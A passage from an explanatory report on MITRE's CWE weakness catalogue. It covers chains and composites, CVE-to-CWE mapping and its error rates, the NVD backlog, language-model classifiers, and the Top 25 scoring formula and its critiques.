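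Christey suspected that some entries had several parents because they combined several weaknesses. CWE-568, for example, covers Java finalize() methods that don't call super.finalize(). The finalize() method cleans up before the program discards an object, and if a programmer writes a new version that doesn't call the original, some of the cleanup may never happen. In CWE 1.0, this entry had one parent for failing to follow a specification and another for failing to release a resource properly. Christey thought that the first weakness might cause the second, or that the entry might combine the two. Parent-child links cannot express either idea, so CWE has other kinds of link for them.

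### Chains

A chain is a sequence in which one weakness leads to another. MITRE calls the weakness that starts a chain "primary" and one that results from an earlier weakness "resultant". The CanPrecede relationship links two weaknesses when the first can lead to the second.

CWE-690, Unchecked Return Value to NULL Pointer Dereference, is a chain of two weaknesses. Suppose a C program asks for a block of memory. The function it calls normally returns a pointer to the block, but if no memory is available, it returns a null pointer, which points to nothing. The programmer forgets to check for this (CWE-252). The program then tries to access memory through the null pointer (CWE-476), and usually crashes. An attacker who can make memory run out can cause the crash.

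The program crashes when it dereferences the null pointer, but the programmer needs to fix the earlier weakness by checking what the function returned and handling the failure. An analyst who records only the null pointer dereference leaves out its cause. Christey says that CWE always treats a null dereference as the result of some other error. He acknowledges an exception, in which a programmer writes a null pointer directly into the code, perhaps as a quick way to make the program exit.

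An unchecked return value can also lead to quite different problems, as in the earlier example of the program that tries to drop its special privileges. It therefore makes sense for CWE to have separate entries for the steps.

CWE-690 is one of only three chains that have their own numbers. The others are CWE-680, an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow, and CWE-692, an incomplete list of forbidden inputs that leads to cross-site scripting. A StartsWith link connects CWE-690 to its first weakness, CWE-252. To trace any chain without its own number, a reader has to follow CanPrecede links from one weakness to the next.

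Christey gives an example of a chain with three steps. A program calculates a position incorrectly (CWE-682), so it fails to put the null terminator at the end of a string (CWE-170). Later code does not find the terminator where it should be and reads or writes past the end of the buffer (CWE-119). Before the team recognised this as a chain, it had placed the miscalculated terminator under Incorrect Calculation, treating the cause of a mistake as a more general version of it.

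### Composites

In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at the same time for a vulnerability to exist. A Requires link connects the composite to each of its components. The best-known example is Cross-Site Request Forgery (CWE-352).

Suppose a user logs in to a bank's website. The browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the login, and automatically sends it with later requests to the bank. The user then opens an attacker's page, which contains a hidden instruction to request a transfer from the bank. The browser sends this request with the cookie attached, so the bank treats the request as the user's own and makes the transfer.

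Before CWE 5.0, MITRE listed four required weaknesses. In the bank example, they would be roughly as follows:

- Origin Validation Error (CWE-346): the bank does not check which site the request came from.
- Unintended Proxy or Intermediary (CWE-441): the browser passes on the attacker's request as if it were the user's own.
- External Control of Critical State Data (CWE-642): the bank relies on security data that it keeps outside its own system, such as the cookie.
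- Insufficient Session Expiration (CWE-613): the user's login is still valid when the request arrives.

If all four weaknesses are necessary, then fixing any one of them should prevent the attack. This is convincing for CWE-346, since a bank that reliably checks the origin of requests can reject the forged one. It is less convincing for CWE-613, because an attack can happen seconds after the user logs in, before even a strict session time limit runs out. Shorter sessions give the attacker fewer opportunities, but they don't remove the vulnerability.

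MITRE retired CWE-613 in CWE 5.0 but still lists it, labelled "deprecated", as a component of CWE-352 (cross-site request forgery). The other three components remain. Taken literally, the entry means that cross-site request forgery now requires something that is no longer a weakness in CWE. The link is probably left over from the revision, but software that follows Requires links will have to handle it.

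MITRE describes the composite as "attack-oriented" and warns that it may change or retire such composites, which it says have not been a focus of its research. It advises analysts to look for the mistake that let the attack succeed. For example, many sites put a random value called a token in their own forms and reject any request without it. If an attacker can predict the token, a weakness in randomness may be the better label.

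### How few causal links there are

MITRE publishes the number of links of each kind when it releases a new version. The table compares version 2.5, from 2013, with two recent ones.

| Link | Meaning | Version 2.5 | Version 4.16 | Version 4.19.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChildOf | Is a more specific kind of, or comes under a heading | 3,174 | 5,289 | 5,557 |
| MemberOf | Belongs to a view or grouping | 344 | 715 | 762 |
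| PeerOf | Is similar to | 142 | 170 | 182 |
| CanAlsoBe | Can, in some cases, also be | 34 | 27 | 27 |
| CanPrecede | Can lead to | 121 | 141 | 143 |
| Requires | Needs as a component | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| StartsWith | Has as the first step of its chain | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In version 4.16, there were more than 37 ChildOf links for every CanPrecede link. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because many ChildOf links have little to do with how weaknesses resemble each other. MITRE counted 4,262 ChildOf links in version 4.8 and 5,285 in version 4.14. View 1400, which includes every weakness, was added between those versions, so most of the thousand or so additional links probably assign weaknesses to its groupings. MITRE also counts a link again if it appears in another view. Cross-site request forgery, for instance, had the same parent in views 1000 and 1003.

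A fairer comparison would use only the parents in view 1000. If weaknesses there still have 1.2 parents on average, as in 2008, the 940 weaknesses in version 4.16 would have about 1,130 parent links. That is still eight for every CanPrecede link. CWE had only one CanPrecede link for every seven weaknesses. It had 13 Requires links, and cross-site request forgery accounted for four of them.

The number of causal links has also grown slowly. Between version 2.5 and version 4.19.1, CanPrecede links rose from 121 to 143 and Requires links fell from 17 to 13, while the number of ChildOf links rose by 75 percent.

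Some links are missing for good reason, since a mistake such as poor input validation can lead to so many others that a full list would be long and not very useful. But the record also depends on editors noticing connections, and Christey said in 2008 that the team had not found all the chains and composites. A missing link between two weaknesses may therefore only mean that nobody has recorded one. The existing links also don't show how often one weakness leads to another, so finding out which early mistakes most often end in memory corruption would take a study of actual vulnerabilities.

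In CWE 5.0, MITRE improved how it describes links, mostly by making similarities and differences clearer. Editors can now record which dimension separates a child from its parent, such as a more specific kind of resource, and mark the uncommon cases where entries overlap. They can also attach a note to a link, for example to explain how one weakness causes another, but MITRE expects them to do this only rarely.

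## How a vulnerability is assigned a weakness

Any such study depends on people having matched each vulnerability to the CWE entry that describes the mistake behind it. MITRE calls this root-cause mapping. According to MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, the industry does not yet do it accurately at scale.

### From a record to an entry

CVE-2026-26014 concerns software that encrypts data with AES-GCM, a common encryption method. AES-GCM requires a different number, called a nonce, for each message encrypted under the same key. The software chose its nonces at random, so it could pick the same one twice. An attacker who sees a repeated nonce can work out the key that protects messages against tampering, and then forge messages.

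A mapper first reads the record and the pages it links to, such as the vendor's advisory and the code change that fixed the flaw. The description in this record mentions random nonce generation, nonce reuse, remote attackers, theft of the authentication key and data spoofing.

The next step is to identify the cause. MITRE warns against mistaking technical impacts or prerequisites for weaknesses. Technical impacts, such as "gain privileges", describe what an attacker achieves, while prerequisites, such as "unauthenticated remote attacker", describe who can attack. In this record, stealing the key and spoofing data are impacts, "remote attackers" is a prerequisite, and the reuse of a nonce is the cause.

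The NVD nevertheless lists the vulnerability under CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this label as an example of mistaking a consequence for a cause. The attacker ends up with a secret key, but calculates it from the encrypted messages. A developer who trusted the label would instead look for code that reveals the key. An entry about weak randomness would also be a mistake, because even good random choices sometimes repeat.

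A mapper can find the right branch of CWE with a keyword search or by working down through a view. A search is quicker here because "nonce" is a distinctive word, and the matching entry is CWE-323, Reusing a Nonce, Key Pair in Encryption.

When a record is vaguer, the analyst has to go down through more levels of the hierarchy. In one of the examples in MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance*, the description gave only "improper access control", which matches the pillar CWE-284. According to a linked advisory, the software did not check authorisation at all. MITRE therefore moved down to Improper Authorization (CWE-285) and then to Missing Authorization (CWE-862), where it stopped because none of the entries below fitted better. It also added a second entry, CWE-340, for predictable identifiers, because the advisory showed that the software numbered its files consecutively and an attacker could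 guess the numbers.

MITRE wants mappers to reach a base or variant whenever they can, and to use a class only if nothing lower is accurate. The last step is to check the usage label, which appears under the title of every entry:

- **Allowed:** mappers may use the entry for real vulnerabilities.
- **Allowed with review:** they may use it after reading its mapping notes carefully.
- **Discouraged:** they should not use it.
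- **Prohibited:** they must not use it. This applies to groupings and views.

CWE-323 is allowed, while CWE-200 is discouraged. A mapper who had missed the difference between cause and impact would have had that label as a warning. CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, is also discouraged. According to MITRE's note, as reproduced in a copy of the catalogue on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, people often misuse it for reports with little information when a more specific entry would fit.

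Mappers don't always follow the labels. CVE-2023-0565, a flaw in the server-management program froxlor, is mapped to "Business Logic Errors" (CWE-840), a grouping that is prohibited for mapping, and the flaw's description only repeats that name. The fix rejects any language setting that is not on a known list, so Nong and colleagues assign the flaw to an input validation weakness, CWE-1287. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips* recommends checking each mapping with a colleague who has different skills and experience.

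### Who does the mapping

The CNA that issues a CVE Record can include a CWE number. MITRE reports that 67 percent of records in the data for the 2025 Top 25 had a CWE number from their CNA, up from 53 percent a year earlier. CISA's Vulnrichment project, which began in May 2024, adds CWE numbers and other details to records after publication. NVD analysts also add their own mappings, usually from the 130 weaknesses in view 1003. According to NIST's *NVD CWE Slice Update*, they originally chose from a list of 19 entries, which NIST expanded in July 2016.

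The NVD also uses two markers that are not CWE entries. "NVD-CWE-noinfo" means the analyst lacked enough information to choose a weakness. "NVD-CWE-Other" means the vulnerability did not match anything in view 1003, although the full catalogue may well have an entry for it. In *Cleaning the NVD* (2020), Anwar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2007-0838, which the NVD had marked as "Other" even though a comment in the same record named CWE-835, the entry for infinite loops. They corrected the weakness field for 2,456 vulnerabilities by searching the text of records for CWE numbers.

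The NVD's part in mapping shrank in 2026. NIST (2026) reported that submissions of new vulnerabilities rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and were almost a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year before. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On 15 April 2026 it stopped trying to add data to every record. According to SecurityWeek (2026), it now prioritises vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, in software that federal agencies use and in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" list. Users can email NIST to ask it to process a particular record.

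Unless a record meets these criteria or someone asks for an analysis, it keeps the CWE number, if any, that the CNA or CISA gave it. That number can be wrong. For example, the program affected by CVE-2026-28211 runs text from a log file as Python code, but the record is labeled CWE-943, the class for injection into database queries. The NVD has not scheduled the record for analysis, so the error remains.

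CISA could fill some of the gap, but until recently it largely repeated the NVD's work. According to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, the inspector general responsible for NIST found that CISA and NIST used the same contractor and often completed the same tasks on the same vulnerabilities. The inspector general's report, Commerce Department OIG's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), concluded in May that NIST had neither cleared its backlog nor kept pace with submissions. By late 2026, then, CNAs were the main source of new mappings, while CISA added to their work and the NVD concentrated on a selected part of the list.

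### The record review of 2025

MITRE asked CNAs to check their own mappings before it calculated the 2025 Top 25. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the team scanned 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025, and its software flagged 9,468 of them, or 24 percent. The software flagged a record if its CWE entry was too abstract or commonly misused, or if a keyword tool suggested a different entry based on the words in the description.

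In August 2025 the team emailed the 281 CNAs that had published the flagged records. By November, 170 CNAs had answered, covering 2,459 records, or 26 percent of those flagged. The answers included corrections and confirmations, but MITRE does not give separate totals.

Not all of the 24 percent of mappings that were flagged were mistaken. MITRE calls its keyword list imperfect, and sometimes the evidence supports only an abstract entry. One CNA with 1,884 flagged records often gave the correct specific entry but also listed its parent. The team removed the parents, which would otherwise have inflated the counts for abstract weaknesses.

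An unflagged record can also be wrong. If a CNA misunderstands a flaw and writes the misunderstanding into the description, the keyword tool will probably suggest the same wrong entry that the CNA chose. The CNAs that answered may also be more careful than those that did not, so even a full count of their corrections would not give an error rate for the rest. Of the 7,009 records without an answer, MITRE's team reviewed only a prioritised subset, including 738 that MITRE had published as a CNA of last resort.

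There is better evidence that mappers are following the usage labels more closely. Discouraged entries received 10.19 percent of the mappings in the 2024 Top 25 and 5.42 percent in 2025. MITRE changed its method between the two lists but also found a reduction under the old method. These figures cover only the 25 entries on each list. Nong and colleagues found discouraged or prohibited entries in over 16 percent of a sample of open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026.

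### How often mappers agree

Two organisations that map the same vulnerability often choose different entries. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compares the NVD with the database of Red Hat, a software company that is also a CNA. Of the vulnerabilities with a CWE number in both databases, 44.3 percent had different numbers. Two different numbers can both be correct. For CVE-2023-38545, the NVD chose CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write, and Red Hat chose its parent, CWE-119.

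In a larger comparison, *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify vulnerability descriptions into 205 weaknesses. For the 244,866 vulnerabilities that already had a CWE number in the NVD, the model's choice matched that number 73.1 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 84.5 percent when a parent weakness and its child counted as a match.

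Nong and colleagues built CWEAgent, a tool that uses language models to choose an entry based on the advisory, the fix and the surrounding code, not just the description. They ran it on 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities with public fixes, then used a separate model to judge each disagreement with the NVD.

| Verdict on the NVD's label | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same entry as CWEAgent's | 7,732 | 49.70% |
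| Different, but the two entries overlap | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| Different, but defensible | 990 | 6.36% |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| Correct, with CWEAgent wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Exact agreement is low partly because CWEAgent could choose only entries that MITRE allows, so it could hardly ever match the 2,536 records with a discouraged or prohibited label. Without those records, exact agreement would be about 59 percent.

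Two of the researchers then checked all 564 labels in the "inconsistent" row and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8 percent of the whole sample. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the other rows by hand and the judging model had missed 16 percent of the wrong labels in an earlier test. The most common error, in 23.1 percent of the confirmed cases, was naming a consequence instead of the cause. The second most common was choosing the wrong entry within the right family, such as labeling a read error as a write error.

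NVD analysts introduced some of the errors by changing records that were already correct. In CVE-2024-42477, a program reads past the end of a buffer and reveals the contents of memory. The record first appeared with the correct entry, CWE-125 (Out-of-bounds Read), but three days later an analyst added CWE-401, which covers programs that fail to release memory they no longer need. Programmers call that failure a "memory leak", and the analyst may have confused it with leaking the contents of memory. In the interview with Help Net Security, Alec Summers of MITRE gave "memory leak" as an example of an ambiguous term.

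Cases like this support MITRE's view that CNAs are better placed to map their own vulnerabilities, but CNAs differ a great deal. In the same study, exact agreement was 83.5 percent for records from Wordfence and 39.2 percent for those from Red Hat. Nong and colleagues treat the CNA as the best available sign of how reliable a label is, but part of the difference may come from the vulnerabilities themselves. Wordfence specialises in the website software WordPress, where familiar web flaws such as cross-site scripting are common and are among the easiest to label.

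Evidence on how often individual people agree is more limited. The two researchers who reviewed the 564 labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, and a test with 100 other cases gave 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so both figures are high. But the reviewers were judging existing labels. Two people choosing from more than 900 entries would probably agree less often, because that task is harder.

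### Testing language models

The 2025 record review was the first to use a language model. Chris Madden of Yahoo built the tool, which had access to the whole CWE catalogue and had learned from sets of accurate mappings. It suggested more specific entries for each flagged record, and the CNAs decided whether to accept them. MITRE found the suggestions a good starting point and noticed that the tool sometimes used details from linked pages that a human analyst would probably have missed. MITRE gives no accuracy figure, and the CNAs' answers would be an imperfect measure of accuracy because the suggestions may have influenced them.

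Other tests do give figures, but they define the correct answer in different ways. CTI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, uses the NVD's labels and accepts only exact matches. Mosievskiy also tested a small classifier on descriptions to which the NVD and Claude had given the same label. Nong and colleagues went through NVD records and kept 100 vulnerabilities whose labels two of the researchers had independently judged correct.

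| System | Test records | Correct answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 1,000 from CTI-Bench | NVD label | 72.0% |
| Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (2026) | 1,000 from CTI-Bench | NVD label | 75.3% |
| Mosievskiy's classifier (2026) | 1,000 from CTI-Bench | NVD label | 75.6% |
| Google's Sec-Gemini v1 (2025) | 1,000 from CTI-Bench | NVD label | About 86% |
| Mosievskiy's classifier (2026) | 27,780 | NVD label that Claude also chose | 87.4% |
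| GPT-5.4-mini, one prompt (2026) | 100 | NVD label that two researchers accepted | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one prompt (2026) | 100 | NVD label that two researchers accepted | 74% |
| CWEAgent (2026) | 100 | NVD label that two researchers accepted | 85% |

The scores are comparable only within a test. Mosievskiy's classifier scored almost 12 points higher on records where two labellers had agreed than on CTI-Bench, but selecting for agreement makes the records easier. A simple program that weighs the words in a description scored 84.9 percent on those records, so most of them need little understanding of the flaw. The 100 records in the CWEAgent test also exclude every contested case. CWEAgent's gain over its main model, GPT-5.4-mini, is more informative than its score. The model scored 46 percent when it had to answer in one step, and nearly twice that when it could gather evidence and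 compare candidate entries one by one.

A group of volunteers and companies is trying to build a better test, the CWE CVE Benchmark, from the mappings that MITRE's experts reviewed for the Top 25 in 2022 and 2023. The group requires every answer in the dataset to be "known-good" but has not yet defined that term.

The group has also not settled how to score an answer that is close to the official one. One proposal counts the steps between the two entries in the full hierarchy and gives a score of 1/(1 + steps). If the official answer is CWE-119, the class for buffer errors, and a tool correctly identifies a stack overflow, CWE-121, two steps below, it scores 0.33. It would get the same score for answering "out-of-bounds read" when the flaw was an out-of-bounds write, because those entries are also two steps apart. The formula treats extra precision and a plain mistake alike, and the group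 now prefers established measures for hierarchical classification.

### Learning from inconsistent labels

Summers is cautious about whether better tools will solve the mapping problem. A language model that learns from abstract or incorrect mappings will tend to repeat them faster and on a larger scale. It can also confuse impact with cause, as an inexperienced person does.

A tool can score well on CTI-Bench by copying such habits. On records that the NVD had labelled CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write, Mosievskiy's classifier matched the NVD's label only 24.2 percent of the time. Almost all of its other answers were more specific entries, such as the one for stack overflows. A tool that imitated the NVD would have scored better than one that followed MITRE's advice. Severity ratings have a similar problem. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*,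 found that models trained on one organisation's ratings can lose up to 40 percent of their accuracy on another's.

But tools can learn from sources other than NVD labels. CWEAgent uses MITRE's definitions of each weakness. Mosievskiy trained a classifier on Claude's labels after reviewing 100 cases in which Claude and the NVD disagreed. Mosievskiy judged Claude's label clearly better in 72 cases and the NVD's in three. In the other 25, both labels were acceptable or the case was unclear. However, Mosievskiy is not a CWE specialist and read Claude's reasoning before deciding, which may have favoured Claude.

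Nong and colleagues found the opposite. Excluding cases where both labels were defensible, CWEAgent was wrong about four times as often as the NVD. The two studies can be reconciled because Mosievskiy counted a more specific label as a win for Claude, while Nong and colleagues put most such differences in the "overlap" row. Language models therefore seem good at making vague labels more precise, but less reliable when they reject a label altogether. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so this may already be changing.

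Missing evidence is harder to fix than bad training data. The description of CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, mentions only a "heap buffer overflow", and the NVD assigned it CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). The output of a memory-checking tool and the code of the fix show that Vim was reading past the end of the buffer, not writing. No amount of training would let a tool determine this from the description. Anyone can look at the fix because Vim is open source, but often only the vendor can do so for a closed-source product.

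The right label can be debatable even with all the evidence. Nong and colleagues correct the Vim label to CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read, but the fix adds a missing null terminator (CWE-170). If the mapper should identify the root cause, CWE-170 seems the better choice, with the out-of-bounds read as its result. Many such cases come from overlaps in CWE itself, and a better tool cannot settle them until people agree on what the label should describe.

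Tools are clearly faster than people. CWEAgent takes about a minute per record and costs seven cents, while three people with the same evidence took a median of 4.2 minutes. Assuming 3,500 new records a month, Nong and colleagues estimate that one copy of the tool, running for 160 hours a month, could label the NVD's backlog of about 27,000 records within a few months, while one person would fall further behind. The assumed figure is probably too low, because it matches the rate at which NIST processed records in 2025 rather than the higher rate at which it received them, but the tool could handle more. If it made mistakes as often as it did in the large study, though, it would produce more than 500 wrong labels for every 3,500 records, and people would still have to find them.

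## How the Top 25 is ranked

Mapping errors carry over into the CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses, the ranking that MITRE publishes to show developers, managers and buyers which mistakes to tackle first. The 2025 calculation covered 571 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp" Weaknesses Insights*, and the 25 with the highest scores make up the list. The scores have come from CVE Records since 2019, before which the list depended on expert opinion.

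### The early lists

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, proposed the list in October 2008. MITRE wrote a draft with 25 weaknesses and 17 more for discussion, then revised it over the next few weeks as comments came in. By the third draft, according to MITRE's *Process* (2009), the group had 41 members from 35 organisations, and roughly half commented on each round.

For the 2010 list, participants voted on 41 candidates. They rated each one for prevalence (how often it caused problems in their own projects) and importance (how much priority they gave it when advising others). Each voter could give at most four weaknesses the top rating on each factor. This limit caused most of the arguments, according to MITRE's *Process* (2010). Each organisation had one ballot, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security groups outline top 25 programming errors for 2010* (2010) put the number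 of organisations at 28.

In 2011 the voters also rated how likely attackers were to exploit each weakness, and MITRE combined the ratings using its Common Weakness Scoring System. SQL injection came first in MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2011) with a score of 93.8. The weakness in 25th place scored 59.9.

Many of the 2010 participants had wanted to use vulnerability data instead of votes, but MITRE thought the public data lacked scale and precision. MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* (2011) gives an example from 2006, when a quarter of CVE entries either lacked information or did not fit any of the CVE team's 37 types of flaw. Voting also drew on knowledge missing from public databases, such as what consultants find in their clients' systems and often aren't allowed to disclose. But the result depended on who took part, and outsiders could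 not repeat it.

### The formula

The next list did not appear until 2019, as Route Fifty's *Top 25 software vulnerabilities* (2019) reported. For MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019), the team took about 25,000 vulnerabilities from 2017 and 2018, corrected thousands of the NVD's mappings and applied a formula that a script can run again each year. MITRE has since changed which records and mappings it counts, but the 2025 list uses the same formula:

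Frequency = (N − lowest N) / (highest N − lowest N)

Severity = (C − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

Score = Frequency × Severity × 100

N is the number of CVE Records that name the weakness. "Lowest N" and "highest N" are the smallest and largest values of N in the data. C is the average CVSS score of the records that name the weakness, while "lowest CVSS" and "highest CVSS" are the lowest and highest scores among individual records. For 2025, MITRE used only records with a score under CVSS version 3.0 or 3.1, because other versions calculate severity differently.

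Suppose the counts run from 1 to 7,001 and the CVSS scores from 2 to 10. Weakness A is the most common but moderately severe, and weakness B is a tenth as common and much more severe.

| | Weakness A | Weakness B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 7,001 | 701 |
| Average CVSS | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Frequency | 7,000 / 7,000 = 1 | 700 / 7,000 = 0.1 |
| Severity | 4 / 8 = 0.5 | 7.2 / 8 = 0.9 |
| Score | 50 | 9 |

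Even if every vulnerability from weakness B had a CVSS score of 10, B's Top 25 score would be only 10. At its current severity, B would need about 3,890 records to match A's score.

In the 2019 list, cross-site scripting had the lowest average CVSS score of the 25 weaknesses, at 5.8, but came second because it had 3,430 records. SQL injection had the highest average, 9.1, and came sixth with 977 records.

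MITRE multiplies frequency by severity so that a weakness must be both common and severe to rank high. It believes a mistake that developers rarely make doesn't belong on the list, however serious it is. This is reasonable for mistakes that really are rare, but the formula measures frequency by counting published vulnerabilities, so a common mistake that researchers seldom find also gets a low score.

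### Why frequency dominates

Frequency affects the ranking more than severity does, even though the formula appears to weight them equally, because counts vary far more than average CVSS scores. On the 2019 list, the most common weakness had 3,545 records and the least common had 177, a twentyfold difference, while the highest average CVSS score was only about 1.6 times the lowest. Below the top 25, counts fall much further, so most weaknesses have a frequency close to zero, and multiplying that by even the maximum severity gives a low score.

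Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, applied MITRE's formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019. They made top lists of every possible length and compared them with lists ranked by frequency alone or severity alone. MITRE's list never differed from the frequency list by more than three weaknesses, and at some lengths, including 20, the two had the same members. It differed from the severity list by as many as 23. Only one of the ten most severe weaknesses made MITRE's top 20.

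They also found a smaller fault in how the formula rescales severity. It compares an average with the highest and lowest scores of individual records, which averages rarely approach. In their data, rescaled severity ran from 0.28 to 0.97 instead of from 0 to 1, which further reduced severity's influence.

Their alternative, which they call MSSW (for "most significant security weaknesses"), rescales severity between the lowest and highest averages. For frequency, it takes the logarithm of the count twice:

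Frequency = ln(ln N) / ln(ln(highest N))

A logarithm shrinks the gaps between large numbers. Galhardo and colleagues found that one logarithm still left the most common weaknesses too far ahead, so they applied a second. In the invented example, weakness B's frequency rises from 0.1 to 0.86. If the averages also run from 2 to 10, severity stays the same and B now scores 78, overtaking A, which still scores 50.

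On the 2019 data, this metric put SQL injection first among the more specific weaknesses. Deserialization of Untrusted Data (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker may have altered, came second with only 83 records. Cross-site scripting had 1,571 records, more than any other weakness, but did not make the top 20.

MSSW correlates well with both frequency and severity, but that doesn't make its ranking right. A tenfold difference in frequency lowers weakness B's frequency score by only 14 percent, which seems too little for a list of widespread mistakes. Integer Underflow (CWE-191) entered the top 20 with 18 records. The new rescaling also gives the weakness with the lowest average CVSS a score of zero, no matter how common it is. Galhardo and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for how to combine frequency and severity.

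In MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022), the Top 25 team reports that it built an experimental version of MSSW and that the criticism "seems to apply" to the 2022 list too. Cross-site scripting ranked second that year despite having the lowest average severity on the list, and several other weaknesses fell more than ten places under the experimental metric. The team added the preference for frequency to its published limitations but did not change the formula.

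One argument for using the count itself, rather than its logarithm, is that a count multiplied by an average is a total. Without the rescaling, the score is therefore roughly the combined severity of all the vulnerabilities that a weakness caused. Someone who wants to know which mistake does the most damage across the industry should want a total, and a common mistake should then outrank a rare one. But a total makes sense only if CVSS measures damage, so that one vulnerability rated 10 is as bad as two rated 5. *Towards Usable Scoring of Common Weaknesses* (Adebiyi and Albanese, 2023) cites research that found no empirical justification for the CVSS formula. If a critical flaw actually does a hundred times as much damage as a moderate one, weakness B should come first, and the remedy is a better measure of severity rather than a logarithm of the count.

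### What an average CVSS score hides

A weakness with 1,000 records that all score 5.5 gets almost the same Top 25 score as one with 900 records at 5.0 and 100 at 9.8. A developer cannot tell from the ranking that only the second weakness causes critical vulnerabilities.

CVSS also combines how easy a vulnerability is to exploit with how much damage it can do. In *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types*, Mell and Gueye (2020) ranked weaknesses separately by frequency, exploitability and impact. They compared rankings by counting the pairs of weaknesses that appear in opposite orders. For the 36 classes in their data, two random rankings differ on about 315 of the 630 pairs. The frequency and exploitability rankings differed on 357, so the most common classes tended, if anything, to be harder to exploit. The exploitability and impact rankings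 differed on 312, about what chance would produce.

A single severity score therefore averages two largely unrelated measures. Mell and Gueye recommend publishing a separate list for each measure. This would suit readers who know what they want to reduce, though three lists are harder to publicise than one.

### The 2025 results

MITRE released the 2025 list on 11 December 2025, and no 2026 list had appeared by 5 December 2026. The table shows the top ten weaknesses and, for each, the number of resulting vulnerabilities that were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

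| Rank | Weakness | What goes wrong | 2024 rank | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Outside input runs as a script in a web page | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Outside input changes a database command | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | A site accepts a request that the user did not intend | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Missing authorization (CWE-862) | The program does not check what a user may do | 9 | 0 |
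| 5 | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | The program writes outside a block of memory | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | Path traversal (CWE-22) | A filename leads outside the intended folder | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | Use after free (CWE-416) | The program uses memory it has already released | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | The program reads outside a block of memory | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Outside input changes a system command | 7 | 20 |
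| 10 | Code injection (CWE-94) | Outside input becomes part of the program's code | 11 | 7 |

Outside the top ten, NULL Pointer Dereference (CWE-476) rose furthest, from 21st to 13th. Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key (CWE-639), in which a user can reach someone else's data by changing an identifier, entered the list at 24th, up from 30th in 2024. The general entry for command injection (CWE-77) fell from 13th to 23rd, and Improper Input Validation (CWE-20) from 12th to 18th.

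The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) counts for all 25 weaknesses add up to 123, although a vulnerability with two CWE numbers may count twice. Seven of the 25 have a KEV count of zero.

The Top 25 weaknesses received 28,336 mappings, while the next 15 received only 3,199, or about 213 each. A few hundred mappings can therefore decide whether a weakness makes the list, and in 2025 MITRE shifted that many by changing how it counted them.

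### The end of roll-up

Until 2024, MITRE "rolled up" mappings to view 1003, the simplified list for vulnerability databases. If a record named a weakness outside that view, MITRE counted it under its nearest ancestor in the view. A heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122), for example, counted as an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). If a weakness had no ancestor in the view, MITRE left the mapping out.

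In 2025, MITRE counted the mappings without changing them, after CNAs had reviewed them. Four weaknesses that were unranked in 2024 entered the list: classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) at 11th, stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) at 14th, heap-based buffer overflow at 16th and Improper Access Control (CWE-284) at 19th. MITRE attributes their earlier absence to the old method. Out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth, probably in part because heap overflows no longer counted towards it.

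Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) fell much further, from 15th to 29th, as MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* shows. It had 219 records of its own in the 2025 data, and one of its children, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges (CWE-250), had another 88. With the records of all its children included, it would have had 633, which MITRE thinks would probably have kept it in the Top 25. Improper Authentication (CWE-287) dropped from 14th to 31st, and the class for memory buffer errors (CWE-119) from 20th to 39th.

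A developer can learn almost nothing from these falls about whether such mistakes have become rarer, because the missing records are still in the data under more specific names. MITRE believes this probably caused most of the large falls, with integer overflow (CWE-190) an exception.

The new method is more useful to programmers, who can do more with "heap-based buffer overflow" than with "out-of-bounds write", and MITRE no longer discards mappings that don't fit a short list. But the counts now depend more on mappers' habits. If one CNA labels every heap overflow CWE-122 and another uses CWE-787, the same mistake adds to two totals, whereas roll-up would have counted both records in one.

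### Parents listed beside their children

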